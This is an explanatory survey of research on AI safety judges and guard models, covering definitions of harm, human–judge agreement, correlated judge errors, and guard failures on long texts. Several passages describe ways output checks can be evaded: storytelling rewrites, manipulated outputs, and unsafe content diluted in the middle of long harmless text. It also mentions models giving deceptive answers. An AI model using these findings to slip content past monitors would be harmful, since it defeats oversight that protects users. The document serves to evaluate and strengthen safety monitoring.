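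The answer-or-refusal judge also receives a label for the prompt. If the label is "harmful", a refusal is correct, and if it is "benign", an answer is correct. This label is the nearest thing to an answer key in these safety tests, but it describes only the request, not the reply. It works for test sets whose prompts are already sorted into harmful and benign. It would not work for the thriller about a chemist, because the request is benign and the judge would mark any story as correct, even one containing a complete recipe for something dangerous.

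Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used a broader instruction in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, a study of safety behaviour across eight languages. Three different models judged whether each answer met "ethical and safety standards", and the majority decided the label. The instruction does not specify whose standards to apply, so each model has to rely on what it learned in training. Voting reduces the influence of one model's peculiarities but leaves the standards undefined.

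### Rubrics and how their marks combine

A rubric divides one broad judgment, such as whether a reply is "good", into separate criteria. The judge decides whether the reply names the main risk, cites the right rule and offers a safer alternative. Each decision is narrower than the overall judgment, and a reader can see which criterion a reply failed.

Zhao and colleagues used rubrics to select training material. For each prompt, a model wrote a short document covering the task, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering. A judge then made eight yes-or-no checks, such as whether the document named concrete consequences, and gave an overall quality score from 1 to 5. About 77% of the first batch of 185,290 documents scored at least 4 for quality, but only 60.9% passed every check. At least 16% therefore scored 4 or higher but failed at least one check.

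A safety rubric needs a rule under which one failure is enough to reject the output, because a dangerous reply can still score well when the marks are averaged. A reply that meets nine of ten criteria averages 0.9, which may be a fair grade for an essay. But if the tenth criterion is that the reply contains no working recipe for a poison, meeting the other nine doesn't make up for failing it.

The wording of a criterion also determines the effect of a judge's mistake. Wrongly marking "contains no dangerous quantities" as met lets a bad output pass, while wrongly marking "contains dangerous quantities" as met rejects a good one. A reported rate of wrongly credited criteria is therefore hard to interpret without the rubric.

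### Comparing an output with reference texts

Jiang and colleagues tried to bring some of the simplicity of an answer key to open-ended writing. Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR), starts with good reference replies to a request. A language model lists the key points a reply should cover, then extracts short keywords for each point from the reference text. On average, the keywords make up about 15% of the reference. Ordinary programs then do the scoring.

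For each key point, a program finds the keywords in the reference and in the new reply, keeping their order and any repetitions. It then computes:

score = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the longer keyword sequence

The longest common subsequence is the longest list of keywords that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has keywords A, B, C, D and the reply has A, C, D, the score is 3/4. The content reward is the average score over all key points. With several references, the program takes the best match for each point. Other short programs check style, such as length and formatting, and the final reward averages content and style.

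Jiang and colleagues use a safety example to explain why one final answer is not enough. They write that a good reply to a harmful request should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and suggest something safer. Their experiments covered instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, but included no safety benchmark.

The formula shows why such a score could not certify safety, and why a low score would not show that a text is unsafe. Suppose a reference refusal has the keywords "risk", "poison" and "helpline". A reply could use all three in the right order and then add a paragraph of disallowed instructions containing none of them. The program ignores other words, so the content score would still be 1. A length check might lower the style score, but it would do the same for a harmless extra paragraph. A safe thriller could also score low because it shares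 almost no keywords with a reference thriller.

### A critic that looks for the worst failure

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, treat a long output in a way that is closer to the structure of safety checking. In their setting, an output is correct only if it meets every criterion that applies. Let R(c) be 1 if the output meets criterion c and 0 if it does not. The verdict is then:

verdict = the minimum of R(c) over all criteria c

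Failing one criterion makes the minimum score 0, however many others the output meets. But there may be too many criteria to check, or even an unlimited number, as with the possible inputs to a program. The method therefore trains a second language model, the critic, to name the criterion that the output is most likely to fail. An external validator checks only that criterion. The critic earns a reward if the output fails, and the model that wrote the output earns one if it passes.

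The researchers tested this on short biographies and on code. For a biography, the critic picks a claim that is probably false, and the validator checks whether the claim appears in the text and is correct according to Wikipedia. For code, the critic proposes a test case and the validator runs it. On eight-sentence biographies by the larger of two models, the method reached a factual precision of 0.889 with about 77,000 validator calls. A method that checked every claim reached 0.867 with about 439,000.

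A safety version could have the critic quote the most suspicious passage and name the rule it breaks. But this version has no counterpart to Wikipedia or a test run, so a person or another judge would still have to decide whether the passage breaks the rule. The critic could also quote a harmless passage and miss a worse one, and the output would then pass.

### One reply under different definitions

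Each of these substitutes needs a definition of harm, and published definitions differ enough to reverse a verdict. Suppose someone asks how to cause serious harm and a model replies with a fluent, confident list of steps. One of the steps is wrong, so anyone who followed the list would fail. The four papers in the table do not score this example, but their wording implies the following verdicts:

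| Source | What the checker looks for | Verdict on the faulty instructions |
|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | "intent and compliance rather than the technical accuracy or feasibility" | Harmful |
| Zhou and colleagues | "operationally useful harmful content" | Safe, if the judge notices the fault |
| Zhao and colleagues, judge of harmful compliance | "harmful/actionable assistance fulfilling the request" | Unclear |
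| Zhao and colleagues, answer-or-refusal judge | "the substantive content the prompt asks for" | Probably harmful |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | "harmful, unethical, or unsafe content" | Probably harmful |

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, and instructions as harmful even if they would not work. Under Zhou and colleagues' wording, a reply whose instructions cannot work should count as safe because they are not operationally useful.

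It is harder to predict how the two judges in *Safety Mid-Training* would mark this reply. The harmful-compliance judge's criterion is "actionable assistance fulfilling the request". The steps are specific enough to act on but would not achieve what the user wanted, so it is unclear whether they meet it. The answer-or-refusal judge has no such condition, and the reply does supply the kind of content requested. The difference affects the paper's main results because its average attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed, combines two definitions of success. The harmful-compliance judge marked five of the seven benchmarks, and the answer-or-refusal judge marked the other two.

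Upadhyaya and Sikdar's instruction exempts refusals and answers that are "incoherent, repetitive, nonsensical". A fluent list with one wrong step is none of these, but if the mistake were absurd enough, a judge could reasonably call the list nonsensical and therefore safe.

Which definition is better depends on what the checker is for. A developer testing whether safety training worked should check whether the model complied, because a model that tries to help and fails may succeed once it knows more. If the goal is to estimate how much danger the model adds, the developer should check whether the instructions work. Even unworkable instructions can cause harm, because a failed procedure can injure the person who tries it.

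Compliance is also easier to check, because the evidence is mostly in the text. Feasibility depends on facts about the world, which conflicts with the closed-domain assumption that reading or running the text settles the question. Checking it would require expert knowledge or an experiment that nobody should carry out. A judge without that knowledge may mistake fluent steps for working ones, and would then give the same verdict under both definitions.

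*A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research which found that a large share of supposed jailbreaks, in which a prompt gets round a model's safety training, produced invented or practically useless instructions. It also cites Panfilov and colleagues, who found that some models respond to harmful requests with deceptive answers that only sound harmful. Such a model is not really complying, but a labeller who sees only the request and the reply cannot tell a deliberate fault from an honest mistake. So even a standard based on "intent" depends on something the text may not reveal.

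### Who asks, in what setting, and what is already public

The same words can be harmless for one reader and harmful for another. Zhao and colleagues give the example of recovering an online account. Knowing how authentication works helps an owner who has lost a password, but it can also help an intruder. A checker can read the user's claim to own the account, but usually cannot confirm it.

Context can also change what the user is asking for. One prompt in the same paper's training data asks how to give someone bruises and is labeled "unsafe". One of the refusals written for it offers to help if the user meant stage make-up or a forensic question. A useful reply would be harmless in either case. A checker that receives only the question and the label "unsafe" cannot account for this context.

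Researchers sometimes withhold context from labellers. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw the original harmful request, not the altered version that an attack had sent to the model. This prevents an attacker's cover story from influencing the label. In a deployed product, the same procedure would also hide honest context, such as a nurse's explanation of why she needs to know a lethal dose. A content policy has to specify which claims about the user to take into account and how much evidence they need.

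If every school chemistry textbook contains a fact, a reply that repeats it adds little danger. A policy based on added harm would allow the reply, while one based on the content itself might not. This argument has limits, because a model, unlike a textbook, can collect scattered facts, fill the gaps between them and answer follow-up questions. None of the definitions in the table mentions public availability. "Operationally useful" comes closest, but it could mean useful in itself or more useful than a quick search. Under the second reading, a checker would need to search public sources, and its verdict on the same text could change from year to year.

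### How far people agree

If people cannot agree on a label, there is no settled ground truth to measure a checker against. Few of the reassuring-looking published figures compare one person's judgment with another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has the clearest comparison. Its researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-benign labels. With only 90 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 88% to 98%.

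That figure measures how well the labellers learned the researchers' standard, since they had received the five-level scale and passed a quiz on it. It does not show whether two people who had not been taught that standard would agree on what is harmful.

The other papers compare human labels with model labels. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found about 94% agreement between human labels and the majority vote of their three judges. Zhou and colleagues had one person label 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Cohen's kappa between the person and the judge on unsafe compliance was 0.86, with 0.92 for English responses, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for a mixture of the two. The researchers leave labelling by several people to future work.

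Raw percentages can mislead when most replies are safe. Zhou and colleagues also compared two models as judges on 250 responses. The two agreed on 95.2% of them, but one labelled 21 responses unsafe and the other 19. Two judges who chose that many at random would already agree about 85.3% of the time, because both would call most responses safe. Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they close:

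kappa = (0.952 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.67

The two judges differed on 12 of the 26 responses that at least one of them labelled unsafe. Both must therefore have labelled the other 14 unsafe, which is just over half.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar's 94% is slightly lower but is a stronger result, because they compared equal numbers of responses that the judges had called harmful and harmless. Chance agreement was therefore 50%, and kappa was about 0.88. Reports of agreement between human labellers also need to include the share of replies that each person called unsafe, since a figure such as 95% means little without it.

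Labellers can also disagree for several reasons. A tired labeller may overlook a sentence. Two careful labellers may interpret "actionable" differently, or they may interpret the policy the same way but one thinks it is too strict. A majority vote corrects the oversight, but in the other two cases it hides a question that the policy writers have not answered.

### Misapplying the standard and having the wrong one

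The faulty instructions can expose two different errors. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, useless instructions are safe, so a judge that calls them unsafe because they sound convincing has misapplied the definition. Under the definition in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a labeller would be right to call them harmful, but that definition would be wrong for a developer estimating how many replies would help someone cause harm. The text and the verdict are the same in both cases, but a more knowledgeable judge would correct only the first error, and correcting the second would require a different definition.

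Most tests of judges can detect only whether a judge misapplies its instructions. Zhao and colleagues gave their safety judge and three other models the same instructions, and found average agreement of 98.1% on a sample of 500 prompts. The person who checked Zhou and colleagues' judge also labelled the same two properties that the judge did. High agreement in these tests shows that different readers apply an instruction in the same way, but it could be just as high if the instruction omitted an entire category of harm.

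The rubric studies that Gupta and Joshi summarise measure false accepts and false rejects separately. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models, holding the rubrics fixed. The weak judge had a false-accept rate of 10.3% and a false-reject rate of 6.8% on medical criteria, and 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific ones. These are errors in applying the rubrics, although the panel may itself be wrong in places. Pan and colleagues tested 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on good and bad cases, ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%. The corresponding Youden index ranged from about 0.11, barely better than guessing, to about 0.70.

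A better judge reduces these errors but does not fix a bad rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong judge, they did not see the rise in wrongly credited criteria that they had seen with a weak one. Yet judges that did not use the rubric preferred the original model's replies to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The training had apparently improved the qualities the rubric measured but worsened others that it left out. This evidence is not conclusive, because the preferences of judges without a rubric may also be mistaken.

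Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics also work better when their writers have reference answers. Models trained with such rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 for models trained with rubrics written without reference answers. For safety checking, the equivalent would be a set of cases that the policy's writers had already decided, including difficult ones such as the faulty instructions.

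Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which reversing the meaning of the criteria cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some criteria out did more gradual damage. Omissions may matter more in a safety rubric. An essay rubric that omits one good quality still rewards others, and good qualities often occur together. But if a safety rubric omits a category of harm, a judge can apply every listed criterion perfectly and still pass everything in that category.

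## How often safety judges are wrong when people check them

Once a team has chosen a definition of harm, it can test a safety judge by having people label a sample of outputs and counting how often the judge disagrees with them. Published results range from 93% agreement to accuracy close to random guessing. The judges differ in quality, but much of this range comes from how researchers chose the outputs for people to label.

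### A judge that matched people on 93% of replies

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether models gave harmful replies before and after safety training. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 200 replies as safe or unsafe, seeing only the prompt and the reply, and then resolved their disagreements so that each reply had one label. GPT-4o-mini matched these labels on 186 replies (93%), Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91%, Llama-Guard-2-8B on 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 82%. Claude Sonnet 5 is much newer than GPT-4o-mini, so a newer general model does not necessarily match a given set of human labels better.

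GPT-4o-mini's 14 errors were very uneven:

| | People said unsafe | People said safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge said unsafe | 99 | 1 |
| Judge said safe | 13 | 87 |

The judge passed 13 of the 112 unsafe replies (a false-accept rate of 11.6%) and flagged 1 of the 88 safe ones (a false-reject rate of 1.1%), which gives a Youden index of 0.87. This is good evidence that people will agree when the judge calls a reply harmful.

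The evidence is weaker for the replies that the judge passes. The sample contained 100 replies that the judge had labelled unsafe and 100 it had labelled safe, a balance that is rare in ordinary traffic. After the most effective safety training in the paper, the judge flagged about 10% of replies on average. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 replies and its verdicts are as reliable as in the sample. About 99 of the flagged replies would be unsafe, but so would 13% of the 900 it passed, or 117 replies. The judge would therefore catch only 99 of 216 unsafe replies (46%), even though it would agree with people on 88% of all replies.

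This estimate may be too pessimistic because a third of the sample came from models without safety training, whose passed replies could be harmful more often than a trained model's. The 13% is also uncertain, because with 100 passed replies the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 21%. Still, Kumar and colleagues call their harmful-response rates "mild under-estimates", and the sample is too small to show that this holds for a model that rarely gives harmful replies.

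### Why rare harm makes agreement look high

When most outputs are safe, two judges agree on many of them by chance alone, which is why the two judges that Zhou and colleagues compared had a kappa of only 0.67 despite agreeing on 95.2% of 250 responses. If one judge flags a share a of the outputs and the other flags a share b, then:

chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Those two judges each flagged about 20 responses and disagreed on 12. The table holds the 12 disagreements fixed, split evenly between the judges, and varies only the number of responses each judge flags.

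| Flagged by each judge, out of 250 | Flagged by both | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 119 | 95.2% | 50.0% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 44 | 95.2% | 68.0% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 14 | 95.2% | 85.3% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0 | 95.2% | 95.3% | −0.02 |

In the last row, the judges agree on 95.2% of responses even though they never flag the same one. That agreement would not help a developer identify the harmful responses.

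A high kappa between two judges doesn't show that either is right, because both may miss the same harm. Repeating a test doesn't show that a judge is right either. Zhou and colleagues sent each of 370 harmful requests to two models five times, and no reply changed from safe to unsafe under their judge, even though 98% of one model's repeated replies differed in wording. This shows that the labels were repeatable, but the judge could have given the same wrong label all five times.

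### Near chance on replies that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports far worse results. It tests judges on one of their main uses in research, deciding whether an attack has made a model give a harmful reply. The researchers took 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and sent them to four open-weight models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27-B and Qwen-3-32B), both directly and with four kinds of automated attack. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies, and the researchers compared those labels with the verdicts of Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

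The study looks at three ways these replies can differ from the ones developers used to validate the judges. An attack can distort a reply's text (attack shift). Each victim model has its own style, which may not have appeared in the validation replies (model shift). Some subjects are also harder to judge than others (data shift). For example, subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence.

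To measure accuracy, the researchers built a subset of 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of model and attack. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. Three of the four judges scored 51%, 54% and 59% overall. When classes are equal in size, the Youden index is twice the accuracy minus 1, so theirs were 0.02, 0.08 and 0.18.

The three shifts also interacted. On replies to direct requests, HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing, and 58% accurate for Gemma-27-B. A judge's accuracy on one model's replies is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another's, even when the requests and the attack method are the same.

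Changing how readily a judge flags replies would not have solved the problem. JailJudge gives each reply a score, so the researchers could assess it across every possible cut-off using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and a value of 0.5 is chance. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's values ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

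The researchers also identified the 41 requests whose replies the judges classified most accurately. Average accuracy on this easier set was 70%. Even that figure is probably too high, because the researchers selected the requests using the same accuracy scores they then averaged.

### How far the coin-flip result reaches

People labelled only replies that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Most attacks fail, and one method made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling everything would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. But this meant that the only harmless replies in the study were ones that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, and other judges are likely to misjudge such replies too.

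An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 replies are harmless and StrongREJECT wrongly flags 50 of them. A second judge wrongly flags 30 of those 50, but only 5 of the other 900. The second judge's false-reject rate is then 60% on the harmless replies that people label and 3.7% on all harmless replies. The study would report 60%, but a developer filtering ordinary traffic would need the 3.7% figure.

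Because of this selection, labellers also never saw the harmful replies that StrongREJECT passed, so the study could not measure how many there were or whether the other judges would have caught them. Its data can show how often the four judges missed harm that StrongREJECT had caught, but not their false-accept rates across all outputs.

The paper also appears to swap two percentages. It lists 1,437 labelled replies as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are more likely to be right, since they add up to the total and the paper says there were fewer replies at each higher level of harm. By those counts, StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four in five of the replies it flagged. The printed percentages would make it wrong about only 22%. A judge can raise this many false alarms even if its false-reject rate is low. If it wrongly flags one harmless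 reply in a thousand, 10,000 failed attempts will produce about ten false alarms.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tested only specialised judges from 2024, not recent general models. Some of the errors may reflect different definitions, because the labellers graded a reply's intent to comply while each judge had learned its own standard of harm. Even so, the study seriously weakens claims about particular attacks, because researchers count an attack as successful when a judge flags its output, and the judges did very badly on those outputs.

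### The same judges on an easier sample, and in another style

Two of these judges, HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, did much better in an earlier test. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) compared four judges with the majority label of three people on 100 model responses, half of them unsafe. HarmBench's classifier was 83% accurate and Llama Guard 3 was 92%. Nobody had filtered these responses to keep the ones that fooled another judge. Some of the judges may also have trained on the same or similar examples, since three of the four came out after the dataset.

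The researchers then had a language model rewrite the responses in a different style while keeping their meaning. When people relabelled the storytelling version, their labels matched the originals on every response, so any change in the error rates came from the judges. The paper's "false negatives" are false accepts in this report.

| Judge | False accepts, original | False accepts, as a story | False rejects, original | False rejects, as a story | Youden index, original and story |
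|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.66, 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40, 0.26 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.84, 0.80 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.86, 0.82 |

HarmBench's classifier had the largest increase in false accept rate, 0.24, passing 18 of the 50 unsafe responses instead of 6. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, but three of the four judges passed more unsafe responses and flagged fewer safe ones. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. Rewriting the responses as bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

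The storytelling figures are more relevant for checking fiction, such as the thriller about a chemist. HarmBench's classifier missed about one in eight unsafe outputs among ordinary replies but more than one in three among stories, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary replies would underestimate how often it misses unsafe fiction. Deliberately manipulating an output can have a much larger effect than changing its style. In the same study, manipulation led WildGuard, the best judge on the original responses, to label every unsafe output safe.

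On the same replies, a dedicated classifier may flag too much while general chat models miss much of the harm. The two studies with human labels fit this pattern, although they used different samples. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were false accepts, while HarmBench's classifier made more false rejects than false accepts on the original responses. Using different judges can therefore lead two papers to report different attack success rates for the same model.

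### Violence is easier to judge than financial advice

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six general-purpose models as judges of replies written by GPT-4o-mini. Of the requests, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire, and 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The models judged the replies in English and in translations into five other languages.

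The researchers had no human labels for the replies, so they measured consistency rather than accuracy. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the idea behind kappa to more than two judges.

| Subject of the request | Raw agreement on safety | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated advice and automated decisions | 74% to 79% | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Violence and similar subjects | 90% to 92% | 0.42 to 0.61 |

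The ranges cover the six languages. On regulated advice, a typical pair of judges gave the same safety verdict about three times in four, which is no more often than chance would predict. On violence, agreement was moderate. Some of the verdicts on advice must be wrong under any single definition of safety, but nobody can tell which judges are wrong without human labels.

One judge could account for much of the disagreement about advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these replies unsafe because a language model should not, in its explanation, give advice in regulated fields. The other judges were much more lenient. If five judges passed every reply and the sixth flagged 79%, average agreement between pairs would be about 74%, close to the English result. In that case, the dispute is mainly about what the rule should be, and a written policy on regulated advice might resolve more of it than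 better judges would.

GPT-4o-mini was perfectly consistent across languages on the safety of this advice. But its alpha could not be calculated, which happens when a judge gives every item the same verdict. Such a judge always agrees with itself, but its verdicts don't help distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones. GPT-4o-mini had also written the replies it was judging.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts in English and Hindi. The judge called one English reply safe but called its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, even though both versions lacked them. The researchers found that this judge was better at noticing suitable content that was present than required content that was missing. A policy that requires a disclaimer may therefore be harder to enforce than it seems.

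### Whether more judges help

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can ask several and take the majority verdict. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But if all nine made the same mistakes, the majority would still be right only 70% of the time.

The loss from shared mistakes can be worked out from the correlation between the judges' errors. Write ρ for the average correlation between two judges' errors. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ², the variance of their average error is:

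(σ² ÷ k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For n independent judges it would be σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The task was natural language inference, in which the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the reference. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6.

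The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the panel was right on about 94%. On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped. The established methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors, even when they had access to the correct answers.

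None of these items concerned safety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes closer, with 300 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people marked the safer reply in each pair. Three recent models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, chose the marked reply 71% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.37 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 68.0% of pairs, slightly below the models' average. Choosing the safer of two replies is also a different task from deciding whether one reply is safe. Kumar and colleagues' judge classified 82.2% of the preferred replies in the same dataset as unsafe.

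Using judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent. On RewardBench, a general set of reply pairs with a known better answer, the errors of frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a smaller open-weight model was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the majority vote's accuracy on the safety pairs from 67.3% to 71.3%. The added judges were less accurate but made different mistakes.

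Wrong reference labels could explain part of the correlation among accurate judges. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong and that each judge independently errs on 3% of items. Nearly all the judges would answer the mislabelled items correctly and be marked wrong. They would appear to be 92% accurate, and their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.59. Hossain and colleagues measured similar values, 92% and 0.56, for the same three frontier models on RewardBench. The same explanation would require about a quarter of the labels on the safety pairs to be wrong or disputed. That is a large share, but people do disagree about what is harmful.

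*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides more direct evidence about safety verdicts. For some requests, its four judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with people. The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the replies that the other three all got wrong. For the three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, it fell to between 17% and 30%. Since the sample contains replies chosen for having fooled StrongREJECT, these figures probably overstate how often judges fail together on ordinary outputs. They still show that a unanimous verdict can be wrong, so agreement between judges cannot replace human labels.

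A safety team could reject any output that at least one judge flags, instead of taking a majority vote. This reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. If two judges each miss 10% of unsafe outputs and their errors are independent, 1% of unsafe outputs get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.60, 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.09, or 6.4%, get past both, so the second judge catches only about a third of what the first one misses. At a correlation of 0.07, only 1.6% would get past both, but a smaller open-weight judge would probably miss more than 10% on its own.

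## Why a long output is harder to clear than a short one

Developers train and test guard models almost entirely on short text, as Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) point out in *LongGuard*. To clear a 5,000-word thriller, a checker has to judge correctly both every passage and how the passages combine. A longer text has more places where a disallowed passage could go unnoticed, and more harmless sentences that a checker could wrongly flag.

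### Judges that read only the beginning

Some evaluations cut a reply short before passing it to the judge. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) tested whether a method of running language models faster makes them comply with more harmful requests. It cut each answer to 1,024 tokens for Llama Guard 3 and to 512 tokens for HarmBench's classifier. A token is a word or part of one, and 1,024 tokens are roughly 770 English words. If the first disallowed sentence came after the 1,024th token, it would reach neither judge.

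The judges' length limits probably changed few of the study's results, because the researchers had already capped answers at 512 tokens for all but one model. That cap removed more text than the judges' limits did. Ling-lite reached it in 32% to 38% of its answers, and the judges could not assess what it would have written next.

This is reasonable for a study of refusals, since a model usually refuses or complies in its opening sentences. With the thriller, however, even the judge with the longer limit would see only about 15% of the text. An "unsafe" verdict could still hold for the whole text, but a "safe" verdict would apply only to the opening. Researchers who report a rate of harmful replies should also report how much the model could write and how much of it the judge read.

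### A short unsafe sample in a long harmless text

Chen and colleagues tested guard models that received the whole text. They took short samples, already labelled safe or unsafe, from 17 existing benchmarks and surrounded each one with passages from English Wikipedia until the text reached one of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. The added passages were harmless, so the correct label stayed the same. The test set had 30,400 texts, of which 17,600 were unsafe. About 63% of the texts were prompts and the rest were model responses.

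The researchers tested 13 guard models in 15 configurations. Two of the models can return a "controversial" label, which counts as unsafe under a strict setting and safe under a loose one.

| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.7% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
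| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 87.9% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 95.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| Mean of all 15 configurations | 73.1% | 23.0% | 86.7% | 88.0% |

Unsafe recall fell by an average of 50.1 percentage points across the 15 configurations between the shortest and longest texts. Safe recall changed by an average of only 1.3 points, which the paper's text describes as a fall, although the figures in its table average to a rise. The average Youden index fell from about 0.60 to 0.11.

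Recall on unsafe content fell least for gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy, and most for WildGuard. The drops were 14.8 and 86.3 points. WildGuard nevertheless had the highest Youden index on ordinary short responses in *Know Thy Judge*, so good results on short text are weak evidence that a guard can check long text.

Most of the guards became more likely to call any text safe as texts got longer. ShieldGemma did so for every text of 16,384 words or more. WildGuard's safe recall also fell, because 39.7% of its outputs at the greatest length did not follow the required format and the researchers counted those as errors. A developer can detect a missing verdict and send the text to another checker, but can't tell from a confident "safe" verdict that the guard has failed.

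The sample's position also affected recall. In model responses, guards recognised an unsafe sample most often when it came at the very beginning. At 256 words, average recall was 0.1 points higher for samples at the two ends than for those further in, but at 16,384 words the gap was 17.9 points. Filler on the same subject as the sample raised recall slightly, by 1.7 to 4.5 points depending on length. So a guard would be especially likely to miss a dangerous procedure in the middle of a very long thriller, though the surrounding chemistry might help a little.

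### Why the filler hides the sample

A guard might fail because a text is long, or because the unsafe sample makes up only a small part of it. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues built a second set of texts in which the same unsafe sample repeats until it fills the whole length. Unsafe recall on these texts fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a loss of 17.9 points. With filler, it fell from 76.0% to 25.1%, a loss of 50.9 points. (Both filler figures match the mean of the 13 configurations that remain without the two loose settings, so they differ slightly from those in the table.)

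Length alone therefore worsens a guard's performance somewhat, but dilution by harmless text worsens it more. The comparison doesn't measure the two effects exactly, because repetition also gives a guard many chances to recognise the same sample. A 100-word sample appears more than 300 times in the longest texts.

The researchers then looked for the cause inside six of the guards. When a language model produces its next token, its attention mechanism gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. More filler leaves less weight for the unsafe sample. A simplified version of the calculation is:

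sample's share of attention = (n × r) ÷ (n × r + m)

Here n is the number of words in the sample, m is the number of words of filler, and r is the weight of a sample word divided by the weight of a filler word. Suppose n and r are both 100. The sample then receives about 98% of the attention in a 256-word text but about 23% in a 32,768-word text, even though each of its words still has 100 times the weight of a filler word. This is a fall by a factor of about four, and the measured share in the six guards fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1.

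A guard gives whichever verdict has the higher score, "unsafe" or "safe". As the sample's share of attention fell, the "unsafe" score's lead shrank. In several guards, the "unsafe" score fell below the "safe" score on some unsafe texts, and the verdict changed to "safe".

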